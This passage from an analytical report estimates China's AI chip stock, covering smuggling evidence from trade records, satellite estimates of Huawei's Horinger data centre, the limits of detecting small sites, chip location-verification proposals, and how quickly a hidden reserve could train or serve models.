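ChinaTalk acknowledges that many of its inputs are guesses. It estimates that businesses' use of models, the largest type of inference work, takes 50,000 H100e. For this estimate, it started with OpenAI's figures for its biggest business customers, added a guess for other American companies and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the total. It assigns another 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial uses, and is least confident in that number.

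The final division matters most:

| Share of chips working | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

ChinaTalk considers this whole range plausible, so almost any supply-side total between two and five million H100e would have seemed to agree with it. The share can also be calculated from the supply total. If China has 2.8 million H100e and needs 558,000, the share is 20%. The match would test the supply count only if someone had measured the share separately, and nobody has done so for the whole fleet.

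The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. By ChinaTalk's figures, the chips working at any moment amount to 237,000 H100e for inference and a yearly average of 34,000 for training. Dividing the combined 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published total of 2.8 million. The published total would still hold if 20% meant the share of chips in service, busy or not, but then four-fifths of China's chips would not be in service.

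The conversion from tokens to chips is unreliable too. For business use, ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour. China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to official figures, which would require 7.3 million H100e at that rate, far more than China has by either count. The official number probably includes text that users send to the models, which chips process much faster than they generate text.

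Growth since then has exposed another weakness. ChinaTalk calculated that a fivefold rise in inference would imply a fleet of about 11 million H100e. China's reported token use did rise about fivefold in the first half of 2026, but the country can't have added eight million H100e in six months, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 in the whole year. Chinese companies must have used more of their chips' capacity, served more tokens per chip, or both.

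So the agreement between the two articles is mostly a coincidence, and the supply-side count is the better estimate. The two totals also cover somewhat different sets of chips. The supply-side count includes about a million H100e rented abroad, without which it would be 1.8 million. The demand article presents its result as the stock of chips China has bought.

### Checking against trade records

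Customs data offers a check that doesn't depend on dealers or court cases. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling could easily produce this $3.2 billion gap. An exporter in Malaysia has reason to hide a banned shipment, but the Chinese buyer can declare it openly because the trade is legal in China. In October 2026, Malaysian officials intercepted AI servers worth $12.2 million that were declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

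At the price Epoch AI used for Supermicro's servers, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, a little over a fifth of the number it thinks smugglers brought to China by the end of 2025. If the declared values include a smuggler's markup of 50% to 100%, the number falls to between 50,000 and 70,000. The records are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, but they cover only one smuggling route.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 4 December 2026) explains that China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them. China therefore counts a server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia as Taiwanese. This helps explain why China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. But if China applied that rule strictly, re-exported Taiwanese servers would not appear as imports from Malaysia.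 The Malaysian gap would have to come from servers that were assembled in Malaysia or that importers declared as Malaysian.

The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. To distinguish AI servers from these, Nanos and colleagues divide the value of shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units. The average is $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which suggests that most are AI servers. The researchers count at least $11 billion of these shipments in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would be about 27,500 servers. If each held eight B200s, they would contain 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled in all of 2025.

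Some of that trade may be lawful, since Nvidia had licences to sell H200s to China in 2026 and servers containing them are also expensive. Some of the declarations behind the public trade data come from people trying to evade controls, although SemiAnalysis calls the data "infallible".

Nanos and colleagues also say, drawing on private sources, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That could be 750,000 to 1.2 million chips, depending on how much power each one needs, including its server and cooling. Even the low end is well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 through 2025, though SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of another year.

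Exports to Malaysia alone are weak evidence of smuggling. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But Malaysia was also building large data centres in those years, and many of the servers presumably stayed in them.

Adding up known data centres gives even less complete results. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare AI clusters across countries and treated the Chinese totals as lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

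### China's share of the world's compute

Estimates of China's share also depend on what they count:

| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Computing power that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled chips, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Computing power in China, including Chinese-made chips, since 2022 | About 10% |
| Number of AI chips in China | About 18% |
| Computing power that Chinese firms can use, including rented chips, early 2026 | About 14% |

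The 10% estimate of China's share of computing power comes from a database that Epoch AI released in October 2026 and describes in *Geopolitics of AI*. The database uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up, and puts the United States' share at 72%. The method works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (Ho, 2026, *US Takes Over 70% of Global AI Computing Power*), so researchers can follow the exports from one place. China has 18% of the chips but 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

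The estimates agree fairly well once they cover the same chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from lawful imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e brings the total to about 1.9 million. ChinaTalk's count without rentals is 1.8 million, and 10% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e is two million. But ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's sales data for most of the lawful chips, so an error in that data would affect both counts.

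The world total is uncertain as well. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating the total by about a million H100e (*Changelog*, 2026). That error was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

China's share falls quickly if its supply does not keep up. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100e, Nvidia would have to make at least 22 million, which is more than the world's stock at the end of 2025. If China had added nothing in 2026, its 1.9 million H100e would have fallen from about 9% of the world's computing power to less than 5%. Ho reports that the United States took 78% of the new supply in the first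 half of the year.

### The forecast for 2026

Early in 2026 Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 800,000 H100e, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. He left out rented chips. The table compares his forecast with later evidence:

| Source | Forecast, H100e | Later evidence, H100e |
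|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | About 40,000 on the mainland by November |
| Chinese-made Ascends | 200,000 | 880,000, by Epoch AI's projection for all Ascends |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through front companies | 120,000 | Up to 550,000 smuggled, from SemiAnalysis's trade data |
| Total | 800,000 | Up to about 1.5 million |

Licensed H200s were by far the biggest part of the forecast. Grunewald now estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by early November, less than a tenth of what he expected. Beijing's import restrictions explain most of the shortfall. Based on later figures, Huawei and smugglers more than made up for it, which would put the total near the top of his interval, although he was wrong about where the chips would come from. But those figures are uncertain, because one is a projection and the other assumes that all the high-priced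 servers in the trade data were smuggled and contained B200s.

Grunewald also wrote in November that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's April figures give a share of 52%. A small drop in that share is plausible because Huawei added many chips in 2026.

The forecast for licensed H200s could still come true late. If Beijing lets in the 600,000 reportedly stored in Hong Kong, China will have received more H200s than Grunewald predicted, and the mainland's total AI compute will be about a third higher than at the end of 2025.

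## Huawei's Horinger data centre and the limits of detection

National totals don't show where the chips are, so researchers look for the buildings that house them. One of the best-studied in China is a Huawei campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the campus is running Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. They base this mainly on satellite images of its cooling equipment.

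### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment indicates how much power its servers can draw. In AI data centres this equipment usually covers the roof or surrounds the building. The combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

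Horinger has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye doubt that they hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling. Epoch AI converts the cooling into power with this formula:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw. A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and width of its fans. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

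Three of the four buildings seem to be running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a record of the site with dated entries, cites vapour above cooling towers, coloured smears in the images where fans were turning, and parked cars. Epoch AI expected the fourth building to start running in December, based on a local government notice of a completion filing in September 2026.

The table gives the whole calculation. The 224 MW in the second step comes from dividing Epoch AI's 170 MW by its 76% occupancy rate, and Epoch AI does not publish that figure itself.

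| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cooling capacity of four buildings, converted to IT power | 286 MW |
| Leave out the building that is not yet running | About 224 MW |
| Assume that 76% of the racks are in use | 170 MW |
| Divide by the power each chip needs, with its share of the server and network | 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs |
| Convert to H100e, at 0.76 for a 910C | 81,000 H100e |

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the data centre. Cottier and Bye infer the type from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips begin operating four months after they are sold. The totals imply about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, of which the chip itself would use a little under 0.9.

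### How far off the estimate could be

The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the high end is almost four times the low end.

Part of that comes from the cooling model. Manufacturers' specifications suggest it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but it has done better in practice. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, within 1% of the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That may be optimistic for new sites, because Epoch AI tuned the model on some of the cases it uses to measure the errors. The model also depends on analysts identifying the cooling equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

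The 76% occupancy rate is an average for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. If Huawei had filled every rack, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e.

Cottier and Bye check their result against Huawei's sales. By their count, Horinger had used 11% of the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. This shows that Huawei had enough chips to fill the site, but not that it sent them there.

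The comparison with the United States holds despite these uncertainties. Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI puts at 1.1 million H100e. Even at the high end of the interval, the share would be only 13%. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when another building with Ascend 950s should open.

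Estimates of a site's compute depend on the ratio used to convert power to H100e. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100e at a larger campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, with 221 megawatts of IT power. That is 17% more H100e per megawatt than at Horinger, although Epoch AI assumes almost the same chips at both sites. Horinger's ratio would give about 105,000 H100e.

Outsiders can repeat the arithmetic more easily than the image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite, but it sells its model to companies rather than publishing it.

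### How much of the world's compute outsiders have located

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a July study of how governments could enforce an international AI agreement, use Epoch AI's data to ask how many chips outsiders can account for:

| Group | Chips, by their account |
|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 million |
| At sites Epoch AI had located | About 3 million (15%) |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 million |
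| Attributed to China, without a company | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million |

They think further work could trace much of the last two groups, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough judgement, and elsewhere they give a range of hundreds of thousands to millions.

The numbers are probably H100 equivalents (H100e), although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. China lawfully bought almost 1.5 million H20s alone, so 1.12 million is too low to be a count of its chips. But it is 5.5% of the world total of 20.2 million, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power.

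Tracing a chip to its owner is also much easier than locating it. Nvidia's accounts and a buyer's statements may show that a company has 100,000 chips without showing which buildings they are in. The recorded owner may be wrong too. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of China's share, so the 660,000 H100e it estimates were smuggled could be counted under "other" owners or under companies that supposedly still have them.

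Epoch AI has since located much more. It estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, but most of the 96 sites are in the United States. Cottier and Bye think a Huawei site at Wuhu is at least as large as Horinger. Together with the VNET campus, these two sites hold perhaps 300,000 H100e, less than a sixth of the compute China had at the end of 2025, not counting chips rented abroad. China's total has grown since.

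### Why satellites miss small sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100e. The limit comes from the cooling equipment:

- At 10,000 H100e, a data centre usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.
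- At 1,000 H100e, air-cooled chillers are enough. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment.
- At 100 H100e, ordinary air-conditioning units can do the job, and the outside of the building gives nothing away.

The direct evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from Joshua Clymer's software for classifying satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

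Searching a whole country is also harder than classifying a set of images. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of five million buildings would produce 5,000 false alarms. Epoch AI warns that its own coverage may miss many sites under 100 megawatts, including some well above the 10-megawatt limit. Together, the missed sites could hold a lot of computing power.

Satellites reveal power rather than computing speed, so the detection limit in H100e depends on how efficient the chips are. The table uses Epoch AI's site estimates, including those in *Google Omaha*, to show how many H100e 10 megawatts of IT power could support.

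| Site or chip | Kilowatts per H100e | H100e on 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 2.1 | 4,800 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 1.2 | 8,400 |
| H100, as rounded by Koopmanschap and Barten | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 0.85 | 11,800 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 | 23,000 |

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that a large Huawei system built from 910Cs outperforms Nvidia's GB200 system but uses four times the power. The same amount of computing power from Nvidia chips, such as smuggled Blackwells, would therefore be harder to detect, and detection will get harder as chips become more efficient.

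Some important clusters are already too small to detect. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would need roughly two megawatts, about as much as the sites that Clymer's program missed.

### What other evidence adds

Electricity records could reveal sites that look ordinary from above. AI data centres can draw power steadily day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings falls after hours. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so a steady 10-megawatt load isn't enough to identify an AI site. Outsiders would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which foreign governments are unlikely to get in China.

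Official documents can reveal a project before construction starts. Bloomberg found that authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 data centres whose owners wanted more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The approvals do not show that the buyers ever obtained the chips.

People who work on a project sometimes leak details of it. According to TechNode (2026), insiders told Bloomberg that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at its future site in Inner Mongolia. At about half an H100e each, that would be roughly 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now. Small sites have fewer staff and suppliers, so leaks are less likely. To encourage informants, the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026, which would create a programme at BIS to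 reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

Intelligence agencies may know much more than the public does. They have their own satellites and informants and can intercept communications, although intercepts may reveal little about training runs, because most of the traffic stays inside the data centre. American officials may have relied on such sources when they said that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly has a credible estimate of China's compute.

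Finding a site may not reveal who uses it. VNET, a data-centre company, has publicly described its Ulanqab campus as a place for large language models. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips there, but labels this speculative.

### Location checks on chips

Instead of searching for buildings, the United States could require exported chips to help prove where they are. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away:

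10 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A fast enough reply from a chip to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China as its location. A slow reply proves little, since the network may just be congested. Developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026).

No American law yet requires such checks. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, quotes the text in *Basic Problems With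 the Chip Security Act* (2026) and notes that location signals are only one of several options. The department could instead choose periodic inspections, which the bill does not require to be unannounced.

Accounts differ on whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia already offers customers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country their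 chips are in, but the company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location signals can protect privacy and would let the United States approve more exports safely.

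The bill could soon become law as part of the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news story posted by the office of Senator Banks, a sponsor of chip controls, lists it and the MATCH Act among three chip bills likely to join the package.

Even a strict version of the requirement would leave most of the existing reserve untouched, including most chips already smuggled into China, because it would apply only to chips exported or transferred after it took effect. It could take effect as late as December 2027 if the bill passes this month. It would also provide no information about Horinger, which uses Huawei's own chips. The requirement would mainly make future diversion easier to notice, ideally before thousands more servers leave a permitted country.

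### Could a site with 100,000 chips stay unknown?

Horinger is about this size. Its 100,000 chips would need roughly 100 to 210 megawatts, depending on their type, which is at least ten times the level below which a site becomes hard to detect by satellite. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and Epoch AI thinks the first AI building was running 20 months later. Such a long project would give outsiders many chances to photograph it, and hundreds of workers and suppliers would know about it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider a site of 100,000 H100e difficult to hide.

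They do not rule it out, though. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports and company announcements, then uses satellites to examine the site. Officials held a public ceremony when work began at Horinger, and VNET announced its campus too. Epoch AI's record therefore shows that it can measure large sites it has heard about, but is weaker evidence that it would find one nobody had mentioned. Some data centres also lack cooling equipment that analysts can recognise from above. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

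Outsiders would probably notice a new campus of this size while it was being built, but they could still be wrong for years about which chips it held, how many were working and who was using them. Smaller sites are more likely to escape notice, and a hundred of them with 10,000 H100e each could hold all of the one million H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot account for.

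## How fast a reserve could be put to work, and how rivals might respond

The owner of a hidden reserve could use it to train one large model or to run existing models for many more users, but both take preparation. Rivals who don't know the size of the reserve may have to decide how to react before they see any results.

### Training one model

Take 200,000 H100e, just under a third of Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025. Suppose the owner gathers the chips at one site, trains a single model for 90 days without a break, and gets 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so:

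200,000 × 1,979 trillion × 0.4 × 7.78 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations

That is about 370 times DeepSeek's V3 run. The largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Elon Musk's xAI released that model in July 2025. The reserve could support a run two and a half times as large. But developers rarely disclose the compute behind their newest models, and the biggest runs of 2026 were probably larger than Grok 4's. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by July 2026, twice as many as the reserve could perform in 90 days.

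The 40% is generous. Meta's 40% for Llama 3.1 was a share of the 16-bit peak, which is only half the 8-bit peak.

| Share of 8-bit peak | Basis | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | The assumption above | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 20% | Meta's rate for Llama 3.1 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 17% | DeepSeek's rate for V3 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

At DeepSeek's rate, the run would only equal Grok 4's. Newer chips could do better than the table shows. As ChinaTalk notes, Blackwells can also calculate in a 4-bit format at about twice their 8-bit speed, and developers have begun to train models that way.

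The owner could also train for longer. Nine months would triple the total, but Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods.

A 90-day run on this scale would use 432 million H100e-hours, more than the 298 million or so that ChinaTalk estimates all AI training in China uses in a year. Researchers would need additional chips for experiments. Epoch AI finds that final training runs take up only a small share of the research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that copies published methods may need fewer experiments, but it would still need some.

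### Serving users

For deployment, take the whole median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e. Assume that every chip serves models around the clock and that each H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, the speed ChinaTalk assumes for business use:

660,000 × 0.8 million × 24 ≈ 12.7 trillion tokens a day

That would serve about 4,600 customers each using a trillion tokens a year. OpenAI disclosed around 200 customers above that level in 2025. If the chips were busy only 55% of the time, as ChinaTalk assumes for ordinary serving, the total would fall to 7 trillion tokens a day.

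The assumed speed is probably too low for comparisons with China's official token counts, which seem to include the text users send. China reported more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. If it had 2.8 million H100e, as ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate suggests, and used them for nothing else, each would have needed to process about 7.4 million tokens an hour. At that speed, the reserve could handle 118 trillion tokens a day. The lower estimate may still be reasonable for work that mostly involves generating text.

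A state could also use the tokens to run AI agents that write software, search for security flaws or run experiments. If each agent used ten million tokens a day, 12.7 trillion tokens would keep about 1.3 million agents working. That number depends heavily on the assumed rate, because token use varies enormously with the task.

Most smuggled chips are probably already in use, because their buyers paid well above the normal price for them. Outsiders may have counted the models and tokens these chips produce without counting the chips themselves. The chips' owners would have to take them away from existing customers or research to use them for something new. Only chips that are idle or in storage would add to China's total output.

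A reserve of older chips, such as those from 2023, also falls behind rivals' newer chips at serving models faster than H100e figures suggest. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The reserve can still become more useful in absolute terms, because better models and software keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance.

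### How large a surprise could be

Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Add the 1.2 million that China had from lawful imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, and the total is either 1.5 million or 2.8 million. If stocks double every nine months, the time needed to grow from the smaller total to the larger is:

9 × log₂(2.8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 8 months

A rival who believed the low figure when the high one was true would therefore think China was about eight months behind its real position, the largest error the interval allows. A rival who planned on the median of 1.86 million H100e would underestimate China's position by about five months if the high figure were true, or overestimate it by about three months if the low figure were true.

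The calculation treats the 1.2 million as certain and leaves out chips rented abroad. Its nine-month figure comes from Epoch AI's measure of the computing power *added* worldwide each quarter. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. But China's stock has probably grown more slowly than the world's. If it started 2026 at 1.9 million H100e and added 1.5 million during the year, near the top of the range supported by the evidence so far, it would double in about 14 months.

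| Measure of growth | Time to add the missing 1.3 million H100e |
|---|---|
| Stock doubles every nine months | 8 months |
| China's stock doubles every 14 months | 13 months |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 3 weeks |

The same counting error can equal a year of production or three weeks of it, depending on whose production it is compared with. None of these figures measures a lead in AI itself. DeepSeek's design for V3 cut training compute about tenfold compared with Llama 3.1, a larger effect than any hardware surprise in the table.

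### Getting the chips to work together

How quickly scattered chips could become a cluster of 200,000 H100e depends first on power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts an H100 at 1,453 watts, including its share of servers and other equipment, and the newer GB200, which provides 2.53 H100e, at 2,090 watts. Excluding cooling, the cluster would therefore need about 290 megawatts with H100s, 165 megawatts with GB200s, or 420 megawatts with Huawei chips as efficient as those at Horinger.

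China could save time by using half-empty data centres that already have power and cooling, or by converting a factory with a large electricity connection, such as a steelworks. A converted factory would still need cooling equipment, which satellites can detect at sites this large.

Even companies that buy chips openly need time to install them. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about six weeks to six months between Nvidia recording a sale and the chips coming into use. xAI's first Colossus site, one of the fastest to grow, went from 25,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a Chinese project matched that six-month pace and then trained for 90 days, it would take about nine months to produce a model, not counting any later training to make it useful.

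Sites of this size are no longer unusual. Colossus was the world's largest when it reached 200,000 H100e, but Meta's Prometheus site had 760,000 by May 2026. The size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months. In China, Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, so a cluster of 200,000 would be about 50% larger.

The chips also need a fast network. Epoch AI notes that each chip in one of Nvidia's GB300 racks can send a combined 900 gigabytes per second to the other 71, but only 100 to chips outside the rack. Servers bought from many different dealers may have different network cards and software versions. Engineers would have to replace some parts and add enough switches and cables to connect thousands of servers.

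Mixing chip models can waste computing power. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, so a smuggled cluster might contain equal numbers of B200s and H100s. Its average chip would be worth 1.75 H100e, so 200,000 H100e would take about 114,000 chips. If each chip got the same amount of work, the B200s would sit idle at every step until the H100s finished. The cluster would then perform like 114,000 H100s, and the 90-day run would shrink from 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations to 7 × 10²⁶.

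Engineers can avoid much of this loss by giving the faster chips more work. They could also train on the B200s alone and use the H100s to generate training data. But every extra combination of chips makes the software harder to write and faults harder to find.

Breakdowns would be frequent as well. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a run on 200,000 H100s would be interrupted about 95 times a day, or once every 15 minutes. Software can save progress and resume the run, but someone still has to replace the failed parts. If the chips were of mixed ages and lasted five years on average, about 5% would fail during the run, so the owner would need some 10,000 H100e in spares.

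Nvidia says it does not service diverted chips. Chinese engineers know its hardware well from lawful purchases, so they could repair or replace many parts themselves. A fault in a new Blackwell rack would be harder to fix without the manufacturer's help.

Huawei can send staff and spare parts to any site in China, but its software is less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have often used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei chips to serve users. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that ByteDance and Tencent planned to do this. Huawei had trained models on Ascends itself, but its disclosed runs used only several thousand chips.

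### Whether more chips can replace better ones

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued on a podcast in spring 2026 that China already had enough compute to build leading models. He said that AI work runs on many chips in parallel and that energy in China is effectively free, and asked, "Why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together". Huang had a commercial interest in this view, because banning sales of Nvidia's best chips to China costs the company revenue and achieves little if China can manage without them.

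His argument has some technical support. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 chips in one high-speed system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and a Huawei system due at the end of 2026 should link 8,192. Systems this large could suit mixture-of-experts models such as V3, because an operator can spread the parts of the model over many weak chips and each message between them is small. Chinese developers who can't buy better hardware also have strong reasons to help Huawei improve its software. Epoch AI notes that changing only the software can alter how fast the same chips serve a model by more than tenfold.

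ChinaTalk replies that adding up chips, or even their arithmetic speed, gives the wrong answer. It illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e. "Nvidiana" has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, in a handful of tightly connected data centres. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million, but only 50,000 are of the newest kind, and those sit in several separate clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana could train and serve the next generation of leading models and Huaweiopolis could not, for three reasons:

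- Older chips can't use the 4-bit format, so they miss the extra speed that newer chips gain from it.
- Weaker chips have slower memory. Huawei's 910C moves 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for a Blackwell, so its arithmetic units spend more time waiting for data.
- A cluster of weak chips has to divide a model into more pieces, so more of the traffic passes over the network, which is slower than memory inside a chip.

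The point about networks is the most important for training. Huawei's 8,192-chip system can't give every chip a full-speed path to every other one, so distant chips share connections that may become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows real work.

ChinaTalk's conclusion is still too strong. Huaweiopolis also has 450,000 mid-range chips, including some older Nvidia models. If it moved enough of them to one site, it could attempt a run like the 200,000 H100e run above. The run would be slower and more expensive than in Nvidiana, but nothing in the example makes it impossible.

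Huang's argument about supply is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's average chip is equivalent to about 0.6 H100e, so Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips to match that, 26 times its expected output. Huawei would struggle to supply even one large cluster with its newest high-bandwidth chip, the Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI expects it to make about 320,000 of them in 2026, which at half an H100e each total 160,000 H100e.

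The gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's will probably last for years. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China allocates 18 times as many wafers to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. If Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's 2028 output measured by memory bandwidth, compared with 1% measured by computing power. A single project can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but China can't make enough to match American compute overall.

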